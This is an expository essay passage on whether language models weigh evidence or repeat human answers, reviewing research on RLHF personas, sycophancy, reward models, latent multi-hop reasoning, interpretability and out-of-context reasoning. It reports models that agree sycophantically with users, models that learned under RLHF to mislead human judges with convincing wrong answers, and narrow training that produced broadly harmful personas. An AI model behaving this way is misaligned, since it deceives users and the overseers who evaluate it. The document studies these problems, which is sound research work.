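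The formula describes an ideal case in which training can set the probabilities for each question separately. A real network uses the same weights for all questions, so training on rated answers also changes its answers to questions that no rater saw.

### Does training select a kind of speaker?

Raters cover only a tiny share of the questions that users ask, so RLHF could do little for factual accuracy if it taught facts one by one. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest how training on some answers could improve others. Training data comes from many writers and institutions, and the reliable ones share other features, such as a formal style and certain claims. A model that predicts text well may group them into a "persona" and infer from context which persona is likely to be writing. Training on truthful answers could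 then make the model continue as the truthful persona on every topic.

Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. They trained it on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 164, which were about unrelated facts. An automated judge rated 39% of Alpaca's answers truthful before training and 74% after. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 10%. Training on ordinary quiz questions brought no improvement, so the gain probably didn't come from practice at answering questions.

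TruthfulQA isn't an ideal test of this, though. Joshi and colleagues point out that many of its questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer, so the model may only have learned to reject odd suggestions. On 83 misconceptions from another collection, truthful training raised the score from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, but untruthful training lowered it to 31%.

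In a second experiment, the researchers trained a small transformer on arithmetic equations, each labelled with an invented author. Each of the four operators had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. Some authors usually used the true meanings and others the false ones. When a new author had used the true meanings of three operators, the model predicted that this author would also use the true meaning of the fourth, but only if the training text included a group of authors who were truthful about all four. The model didn't generalise this way when every author was right about some operators and wrong about others.

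Joshi and colleagues could recover both the true and the false result from the model's internal vectors just before it answered, whichever author it was imitating. The model had apparently computed both and then given the one that suited that author. They suggest this may be why training for truthfulness works in larger models, since the training would only have to change which answer the model gives.

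If RLHF works like this, it makes the model better at choosing between human answers but doesn't make it weigh evidence. Joshi and colleagues accept that the truthful persona couldn't help where the training text contains no truthful statements. RLHF would make a model trained on text from before 1980 even more likely to repeat the textbooks' mistake about the cause of ulcers.

Later work supports the broader idea that narrow training can change a general persona. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on bad advice in single fields such as health, and the model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They linked this to a feature inside the network that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Anthropic also writes in *Claude's Constitution*, its description of how it wants its models to behave, that training Claude on quite narrow behaviour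 often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is. Both sources concern conduct more than factual accuracy, so they support the idea of a truthful persona only indirectly.

### Rewards for agreeing with the user

The raters' own misconceptions are one source of factual error. Another is sycophancy, where a model agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic model also repeats a human answer, but takes it from the prompt instead of its training text. A user's opinion can be weak evidence, so a small shift towards it may be reasonable. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises research which found that models shift further than rational inference would justify, and that users rate sycophantic answers as higher in quality.

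The effect on accuracy was large in early chatbots. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five models by adding a tentative wrong suggestion to factual questions ("I think the answer is ... but I'm really not sure"). Accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. GPT-4 was the most robust.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examines whether human ratings cause models to agree with users' beliefs. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, using a public set of Anthropic's ratings, and a statistical model then estimated which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability that they would prefer an answer by more than about 6%.

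Sharma and colleagues also used 266 misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. It scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because the researchers had selected each endorsement from 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers who weren't allowed to look anything up also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. The explanations evidently made a difference, so these rewards depended partly on arguments, or at least on text that looked like an argument.

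Shapira and colleagues ran a similar test on public reward models. For each question that included a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the endorsements had the higher average reward. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where endorsements had the higher average reward and more accurate on the others, as the formula predicts.

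Some of this bias may come from raters who share the user's misconception and prefer the answer they believe. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that ratings are most biased when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

The newest measurements suggest that raters' preference for agreement is fairly weak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues studied three sets of ratings in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers employed by Anthropic, Chatbot Arena from members of the public who vote on answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment from raters in five countries. A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

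| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

For factual claims, raters favoured agreement most when the user was right. This is hardly a fault in the ratings, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model could still learn from them that agreement is rewarded in general. More worryingly, raters in Chatbot Arena strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims. The Community Alignment ratings don't show this strong preference, which suggests that it depends on who the raters are and what instructions they receive.

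The grader matched the majority verdict of three human judges on 92% of a sample. But it also had to classify claims as valid or invalid, and a language model may do this by repeating human answers. If the grader repeated a misconception held by both the user and the raters, it would count agreement with the user as appropriate.

Sycophancy also has causes other than ratings. In the same study, 14 models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often when a profile of the user came right before the question.

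### Rewards for sounding right

A persuasive false answer can also win over a rater who had no opinion beforehand. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. They used two reward models, one trained on judgements of this task and the other on general ratings from Chatbot Arena. People had three minutes to judge each answer. The share they approved rose by 6 to 9 percentage points after RLHF, though the answers were hardly more accurate. With the task-specific reward model, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

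*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) later reported serious problems in the code for this experiment. The reward model never saw the story. The model being trained saw only a short extract, which didn't contain enough information to answer about 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward could therefore hardly favour correct answers, and the model could learn only to make convincing arguments.

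Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, the full stories and the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the stories. They corrected only one of the original three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study, so people might still find the corrected model's wrong answers more convincing. But the comparison suggests that raters reward correct answers when they have the evidence, and plausible wording when they don't.

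### Rewards from checked answers

Developers now use automatic checks for part of what raters used to judge. In January 2025, the company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its R1 model to reason largely by rewarding correct final answers to mathematical problems and code that passed tests. Katherine Tian and colleagues had applied a similar idea to factual text in 2023. They split a model's answers into single claims, checked these automatically against Wikipedia and trained Llama 2 to prefer the answers with more support. The trained model's error rate in biographies was 58% lower than that of the standard chat version.

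Some of these checks examine first-order evidence. A proof checker verifies each step of a formal proof, so it would reject a faulty proof even if every mathematician believed the theorem. But for most factual questions, the check compares the model's answer with a reference answer written by a person or with an encyclopedia article. The reward still depends on a human answer, though one prepared more carefully than a crowdworker's impression. If developers had used medical textbooks from the 1970s as the reference, a model that attributed ulcers to bacteria would have received no reward.

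Shapira and colleagues attribute a bias towards agreement in checkable tasks to a badly specified check, since a correct check would separate right answers from wrong ones. This is reasonable for code and proofs, but nobody knows how to specify such a check for an open scientific question without relying on someone's judgement of the evidence.

If training rewards only the final answer, a model that remembers the capital of Australia earns the same reward as one that infers it from other facts. Such rewards could still encourage a model to weigh evidence if the questions were new to it. When a model hasn't stored an answer but could work it out from what it knows, working it out is the only reliable way to earn the reward. Training on trivia, by contrast, would mostly strengthen recall.

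Developers can also replace the rater with a language model that grades answers by a written rubric. This doesn't remove misconceptions that the grader shares, and the rubric can introduce its own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a grader favour agreement. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed some of these values. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with the emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The effect is small given that they chose the values to produce it, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

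### What developers ask for when evidence and consensus diverge

Developers also publish documents on how their models should answer. Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*) and uses it in training. In the constitution, Anthropic writes that being helpful does not mean pleasing the user. As part of its standard of honesty, it asks Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even if the result conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. This standard is close to the counterfactual definition of weighing.

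OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In its 2025 editions, OpenAI asks the model to be objective, draw on reliable sources and give competing views attention in proportion to the evidence for them. A model could largely meet this standard by repeating reliable sources, since these usually reflect the balance of evidence.

Neither document shows how the models arrive at their answers. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. During training, a person or another model has to judge whether an answer fits the evidence, and may rely on the official position when judging.

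A model may be repeating human answers even when it contradicts an official body. In early 2020 the World Health Organization saw no good reason for healthy people to wear face masks in public, but it changed its advice that June. A current model that calls the earlier advice mistaken may have weighed the studies on masks, or it could equally be repeating the many people who have since said so.

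## Can a model weigh evidence without writing out its reasoning?

Evans's question about whether Eisenhower was born before Orwell tests whether a model can reason without writing anything down, which researchers call latent reasoning. Unless some text compares the two men, the model has to recall both birth years and compare them before it writes the first word of its answer.

The question isn't a good test by itself, because a model that guesses will be right half the time. A model might also get it right by vaguely associating Eisenhower with an older generation. That would work for men born 13 years apart but not one year apart, which may be why Evans found that GPT-4 had trouble when the birth years were close. Most experiments since then have used questions with many possible answers.

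### Why the order of the layers matters

A typical test question asks for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Answering it takes two steps, called hops. The first finds the performer, John Lennon, and the second finds his spouse, Yoko Ono. Lennon, who appears in neither the question nor the answer, is the bridge entity. If $r_1$ maps a song to its performer and $r_2$ maps a person to their spouse, the answer is $r_2(r_1(\text{Imagine}))$. The model can't apply $r_2$ until it has the result of $r_1$.

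Answering immediately is hard when the model must identify Lennon before it can look up his spouse, because its layers run in a fixed order, once each per forward pass. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes a network that stores the first fact around its 20th layer and the second around its 10th. By the time this network has identified Lennon, it has already passed the layer that stores who his spouse is. A chain of thought avoids the problem, because once the model has written "John Lennon", the next pass can look up his spouse from the first layer on.

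If the model stored each fact in one layer at a random depth, the fact needed first would come before the other half the time. The chance that $k$ facts are in the right order would be $1/k!$, or one in six for three facts. But a model may store the same fact more than once. With two copies of each fact at random depths, a two-hop chain fails only if both copies of the second fact come before both copies of the first, which happens one time in six. Balesni and colleagues therefore treat 50% as the minimum to expect if the order of the layers were the only obstacle.

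The question about Eisenhower and Orwell is easier in this respect because neither birth year depends on the other. The model can look up both at once and then compare them.

A network could also avoid the chain by learning the combined relation directly, for example by linking songs to their performers' spouses. According to *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), it remains unclear whether models do this or break a question into single hops.

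### Tests with real facts

A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't prove that the model combined two facts. For example, one such question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, but a model could give that answer just because many texts mention both Johansson and the United States. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) reports that for 85% of the questions in an earlier two-hop set, the subject and the answer appeared together in a public training corpus.

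They built a new set of 7,232 questions and dropped any whose first and last entities appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They also asked each question with the person's name removed, and excluded it if the model still answered correctly. They counted only questions for which the model could supply each of the two facts separately. They left out comparison questions, such as who was born first, because guesses are often right.

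Yang and colleagues tested 41 models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did best. The table gives the percentage of questions that each of these two answered correctly without writing out its reasoning.

| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |

With a chain of thought, GPT-4o got 92.8% right. The overall scores for immediate answers mostly reflect the questions about years, which make up 96% of the set. Only 166 questions have a country as the bridge, but the results on these show that models can combine facts well in some cases. Scores for some types of question stayed high when Yang and colleagues also used Google Search to look for pages that mentioned both entities.

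They suggest that facts about countries appear together more often in training data. The way models recall facts may also help, since early layers probably add a person's country, among other attributes, to the person's vector even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. The first hop would then finish early, leaving most of the layers for the second. In Mistral 7B, Yang and colleagues did detect the bridge entity inside the network more often when it was a country than when it was a year.

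However, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the network correctly identified the bridge entity, but its later layers often didn't use it.

For most models, researchers can only estimate which entities appeared together in training. OLMo 7B is an exception, because its developers published its training text in order. For 110 suitable questions, the model had learned both of the necessary facts at some point in training, and it answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point. In 12 of those 13 cases, it learned the separate facts first and began to answer the combined question later, although the first and last entities had never appeared together in the text it had been trained on. The number is small, but these answers are hard to explain as repetition.

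### Tests with invented facts

Balesni and colleagues ruled out memorised answers by making up the facts. They invented 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", using ordinary short words as the names of people and cities. They then trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 phrasings of each fact. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included a question that required combining the two facts, along with its answer, to teach the models the task. They tested the models on the other 243 chains.

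The models recalled the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

The researchers tested whether the order of the layers caused the failures. They trained Llama on the first facts using only the early layers and on the second facts using only later layers, so that each chain was in the right order. Immediate answers stayed close to chance, though this training also made the model worse at recalling the separate facts. Rewarding the model for representing the bridge entity in the middle of the network didn't help either. So the layer-order argument explains why a chain may fail, but putting the facts in the right order isn't enough to fix it.

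The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document, but perhaps only because they learned to associate Russ with Showing directly. They also did better when the prompt supplied the facts, so that they didn't have to recall anything.

In the last experiment, only the first fact was invented. Llama learned, for example, that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to say who created her favourite language or when it was released. It knew the real facts in about 65% of cases and answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly, far above chance. No human text states who created Nadia's favourite language, because Nadia doesn't exist. If the researchers had made her favourite language Python, the correct answer would have been different. At least some immediate answers therefore depend on evidence, by the counterfactual definition.

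It's not clear why one invented fact works and two don't. Balesni and colleagues conjecture that when a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to output "Hay" in a form it can't use as the input to another lookup. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama also learned to output "Scala" and could still use it. Perhaps a model can use a familiar entity such as Scala more easily because the name appeared in many other contexts during training.

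### How far newer models have come

The models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, published a test of newer ones. Most of his questions linked unrelated facts through numbers, such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) He didn't search training text for each pair of entities, but few people would have written about such odd pairings. He also chose question types for which always giving the most common answer would score under 5%. When allowed to reason in writing, Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.8% right.

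Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly without written reasoning, while GPT-4 answered 9.7% and 3.9% correctly. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

The Gemini scores are from a version of the test with filler tokens, which are extra tokens with no useful content. Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, and the model then had to answer immediately.

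| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

Each filler token has its own vector, which gives the network more room to work in parallel. It might, for example, attempt the same lookup in several places. The number of layers still limits how many steps can each depend on the one before, because in each layer a token's vector can draw only on what the previous layer computed for that token and earlier ones. Repeating the question helped about as much as filler, perhaps because the whole question is already available to the model when it processes the second copy.

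The results for different numbers of hops also suggest a limit on how many hops a model can make. If each extra hop succeeded 60% of the time, Gemini would get 36% of three-hop questions right, close to the actual 34%. It would also get about 22% of four-hop questions right, but its actual score was near chance. Opus 4.5 could follow four links with over 75% accuracy when Greenblatt put tables of all the facts in the prompt and repeated the tables and the question. The network evidently has enough layers for four simple matches, so recalling each fact from the weights may use up those layers.

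Greenblatt was cautious about the Gemini scores because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning. To prevent reasoning, he started the model's answer for it, showed it 20 examples of immediate answers, and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. But the service he used to reach the model might sometimes have failed to report reasoning. He thought there was slightly less than a 10% chance that a problem like this had greatly inflated the scores. The near-chance results on four-hop questions are evidence against this, since written reasoning would have made those questions easy.

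Progress has also been uneven, with the newer Opus 4.5 doing worse on this test than Opus 4. As in Yang and colleagues' study, the score depends heavily on the choice of facts. Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% on questions about better-known facts.

### What fits into an immediate answer

Recalling trivia is only one kind of latent reasoning. In June 2026, Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reported a wider study with Greenblatt and others. They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, questions from 43 benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and prevented them from writing any reasoning before they answered. They then compared each model's success with the time $t$ that people need for the same question, by fitting the curve

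$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha - \beta \log t)}}$$

The model's time horizon is the value of $t$ at which this probability is one half, so $\log t = \alpha/\beta$. For GPT-5.5 it was about three minutes. The horizon has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. An earlier study found that the horizon doubled about twice as fast for software tasks on which models may write out their reasoning.

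Claude Opus 4.7 estimated many of the human times, though the trend was similar when Ward and colleagues used only measured times. They also note that some of the questions test factual recall. A person might need several minutes to work out something that a model has stored, so a question that takes a person three minutes doesn't always require that much reasoning from the model. On the other hand, models trained to reason in writing may do unusually badly when they have to answer at once.

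The study measures what models can do when they can't write out their reasoning, but it doesn't show how they answer ordinary factual questions. GPT-5.5 may be able to do three minutes' worth of mathematics in an immediate answer and still repeat an encyclopedia's explanation when someone asks what causes ulcers.

### From chaining facts to weighing evidence

A model answering a two-hop question only has to find one fact at each step, with no conflicting evidence to consider. Judging what causes ulcers would require it to consider many conflicting observations and decide how much each one matters.

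This is harder in most ways, but it may need fewer steps in sequence. Let $h$ be a hypothesis and $e_1, \dots, e_n$ the observations. If the observations are independent given whether $h$ is true, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\log \frac{P(h \mid e_1, \dots, e_n)}{P(\neg h \mid e_1, \dots, e_n)} = \log \frac{P(h)}{P(\neg h)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(e_i \mid h)}{P(e_i \mid \neg h)}$$

Suppose a model starts undecided about whether bacteria cause ulcers. One report is four times as likely if they do, another is twice as likely, and the last is one third as likely. The odds become $4 \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{8}{3}$, a probability of about 73%. With logarithms, the model only has to add 1.39, 0.69 and −1.10. It can look up all the reports at the same time, and a transformer already adds up the outputs of its components.

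Greenblatt asked models to add several recalled numbers at once, such as Rosalind Franklin's age at death and the number of crusades to the Holy Land. With two numbers, Gemini 3 Pro gave the exact total 89% of the time and Opus 4.5 86%. Models could handle more numbers in a sum than hops in a chain, as one would expect if recalling facts in parallel is easier than recalling them one after another.

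With six numbers, 75% of Gemini's answers were within 10 of the correct total, although the median total was 288. An approximate sum is often good enough for weighing evidence, because a small error rarely changes which hypothesis has the most support. But Gemini's totals were usually too low, perhaps because it sometimes left out a number. Leaving out a piece of evidence in a real judgement could matter a lot if it was the only report against the popular view.

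The test is still much easier than judging a scientific question. The prompt names every fact the model needs, whereas a question about ulcers wouldn't mention a pathologist's report from 1940. All the numbers in the sum also count equally, so the model doesn't have to judge how reliable they are.

Nobody has published the answers to these odd sums and chains, so the model has almost nothing to repeat. The experiments therefore show that a model can use evidence when it has no human answer to rely on. But Evans's claim is mainly about questions people have already answered, and a model might never use its ability to reason when answering those.

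### Evidence inside the network

Researchers can sometimes observe both processes in the same answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its answers. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network. It consists of 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. They then mapped which features contributed to an answer, and checked the map by changing those features in the original model.

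Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin. So the model partly derived the answer and partly relied on something closer to a stored association.

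In another case, several pieces of evidence favoured competing hypotheses. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and it immediately answered "visual disturbances".

The word "preeclampsia" (a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure) did not appear in the prompt, but the patient's symptoms together activated features for it inside the network. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. The preeclampsia features then activated features for symptoms that would confirm the diagnosis, including visual disturbances. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's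 most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder disorders.

This is much more like weighing evidence than linking trivia is. The model combined several observations, considered more than one explanation, and chose a question that fitted the leading one. It probably learned from medical texts how much each symptom matters, but so do doctors, and the model applied that knowledge to a particular patient.

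However, this was a textbook case, and the prompt supplied all the evidence. In a similar example, the model suggested asking a tired and breathless man about chest pain. The features for an acute heart problem received only weak input from his symptoms, and Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. The examples show that a model can combine evidence in this way, but not how often it does.

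### Do recall and reasoning use different parts of the network?

If reasoning used a separate part of the network, researchers could switch that part off and see which answers changed. An answer that stayed the same would probably be a repeated human answer. In July 2026, Anthropic published a study that comes close to this experiment, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that says we are conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once.

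The researchers looked for directions in a model's internal vectors that make it more likely to produce a particular word, either now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they computed the average effect of a small change in the vector $h_\ell$ on the final vectors at the same and later positions:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

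The average covers a thousand texts, so it reflects what a direction generally leads the model to write rather than its effect in one context. Multiplying this average by the stored vectors for the vocabulary gives a direction for each word. The researchers call the space of sparse combinations of these directions the J-space.

The J-space often contains intermediate steps that the model never writes. When a prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the J-space, and when the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-hop questions, replacements like this changed the answer to the one matching the new intermediate step 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

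The study also directly shows the steps of a calculation happening in order through the layers. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 represented 21 most strongly about 71% of the way through the network, 42 slightly later, and the answer, 49, only in the last layers.

To see what depends on the J-space, the researchers removed its ten most active directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to almost zero, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed near normal. This looks like a separation between reasoning and recall.

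But scores also fell sharply on translation, summarising and TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer to a quiz question itself. In another experiment, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space, and the model gave China's capital when asked for France's. Naming a capital needs only ordinary recall, so recall can use the J-space too. The division may depend more on whether a model produces an answer or recognises one among the options.

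Removing the J-space therefore doesn't show whether the model repeated an answer or reasoned it out. A wrong answer afterwards could mean that the model had been weighing evidence, or that it could no longer recall the fact. The exchanges are more informative because they show that a particular intermediate step affected the answer. They would be more useful still if the step were a piece of evidence, such as a clinical finding, and the model also had a stored human answer that conflicted with it.

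### Trained intuition

A model might also weigh evidence by trained intuition, without steps that researchers could identify. The preeclampsia diagnosis may have been partly intuitive, since all the symptoms contributed to it at once.

Like some experts, models can't always describe accurately how they do things. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total on one path and working out the last digit on another. When asked how it got 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

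The J-space study found other processing that doesn't depend on steps the model could easily put into words. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence, so it was using evidence about the language that the replacement hadn't affected.

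Pretraining teaches models to recognise Spanish very well, because nearly every word of a Spanish text shows whether the model identified the language correctly. Scientific claims rarely come with such direct feedback. The text that follows a claim usually reflects what people thought of it, so the intuition a model learns from it may be mostly about which claims people accept.

A model that doesn't write out its reasoning could still go beyond any particular human answer. If it was trained on reports of many failed attempts to repeat experiments, it might learn that surprising results from 20 participants often don't hold up. It could then immediately rate a new study of that size as doubtful, however confident its authors were. If it would rate the same study as less doubtful with 2,000 participants, its judgement would be based on evidence.

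Developers could also train such intuitions deliberately, by distilling a model's written evaluations into immediate answers. Balesni and colleagues describe a successful method of this kind for arithmetic, which gradually removes written steps until few are left. Arithmetic answers are easy to check, however. If a model's written evaluations of medical claims mostly deferred to textbooks, the model would learn to defer to them without writing anything. It could also memorise the conclusions instead of learning how to judge, and then it would have no reliable intuition about claims it hadn't evaluated before.

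## Can a model weigh evidence while it is being trained?

A model might also weigh evidence during training, before anyone asks it a question. Suppose its training text gives the distances from an unnamed city to 500 cities whose positions the network has already stored. The network could memorise each distance separately, or it could store the unnamed city's latitude and longitude, from which all 500 distances follow. Storing the position takes much less room and also predicts distances that the text doesn't contain. If the position is that of Paris, the network has in effect identified the city, although the text never names it.

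Researchers call it out-of-context reasoning when a model draws a conclusion from facts that were spread over its training data and are absent from the prompt. Answering a two-hop question is one example, but the model may combine the facts only when it is asked. If a model could draw conclusions during training, the fixed number of layers would matter less, because training updates the weights many thousands of times and could take in far more evidence than a single forward pass through the network.

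However, training directly rewards only predicting the next token, which a large enough network can do by memorising the distances instead of drawing such conclusions.

### The reversal curse

Evans doubted that models infer much during training, partly because of the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they then gave the models the description, the right name was no more likely than random words, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

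Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Yet a model can make this kind of reversal when the statement is in its prompt. It just doesn't seem to use that ability when it is trained on the statement.

The training loss makes this less surprising. Training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington makes "the director of" more probable after her name. The model predicts from left to right, so the sentence doesn't train it to produce her name after the film's title.

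Several remedies change what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in a text. GLM got about 80% right on a reversal task, and Llama got 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and similar phrases intact. The models did far better on reversed questions. Golovneva and colleagues also explain that more text doesn't solve the problem because most facts are rare, so even the whole internet would leave many of them hard to reverse.

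These remedies work, but probably by training the model on the missing direction rather than by getting it to infer "B is A" from "A is B".

In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues compared putting new facts in a model's prompt with training the model on them. Models generally drew more conclusions from facts in the prompt, though they could sometimes infer the reverse of a trained relationship if it belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. Training worked better when the researchers had a model write out inferences from the facts and added these to the training data. In that case, any weighing of evidence happens when the model writes the inferences, and training only stores the results.

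### Inferring a hidden fact from scattered observations

The strongest evidence that training can produce new conclusions comes from a 2024 experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. They trained GPT models on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code name. The trained model could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it, with no distances in its prompt and without writing out any reasoning.

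Other tests gave similar results. A model trained only on the outcomes of single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. A model trained only on pairs of numbers $(x, f(x))$ could output the definition of $f$ and compute its inverse. Treutlein and colleagues also report that the ability is unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for complicated hidden facts.

These answers meet the counterfactual definition of weighing. No text identified the city as Paris, and with different distances the model would presumably have named a different city. The network probably linked the code name to Paris during training. It seems unlikely that the model recalled many separate distances and located the city within one forward pass, given how much trouble models have with chains of three or four facts.

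In December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues, again including Evans, reported that they had trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless personal details that all fitted Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. No single detail identified him, but together they did, and the trained model took on his persona.

One plausible reason a model can do this but fail to reverse a simple sentence is that the hidden fact helps it predict the training text. Once the network treats the code name as Paris, its loss falls on every distance at once. Knowing that the director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington doesn't help it predict any sentence in Berglund and colleagues' training data, because every sentence about her gives her name first. If this is right, a model in training tends to draw only the conclusions that make the text easier to predict.

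This would limit what a model could learn from the evidence on ulcers during training. If a model trained on text from before 1980 concluded that bacteria cause ulcers, it would predict a few pathologists' reports slightly better. But it would predict the textbooks worse, unless it also kept track of what textbook authors believed. The training data for Treutlein and colleagues' models had no such conflict, because all the observations agreed and nobody had stated a wrong answer.

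### Learning which sources to trust

A model could deal with conflicting text by giving more weight to reliable sources. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training teaches models to do this. They used a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models.

1. They took 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each, and replaced most of the names with random strings as aliases. They also wrote definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source. The tags were random strings too, so the model couldn't know anything about them beforehand.
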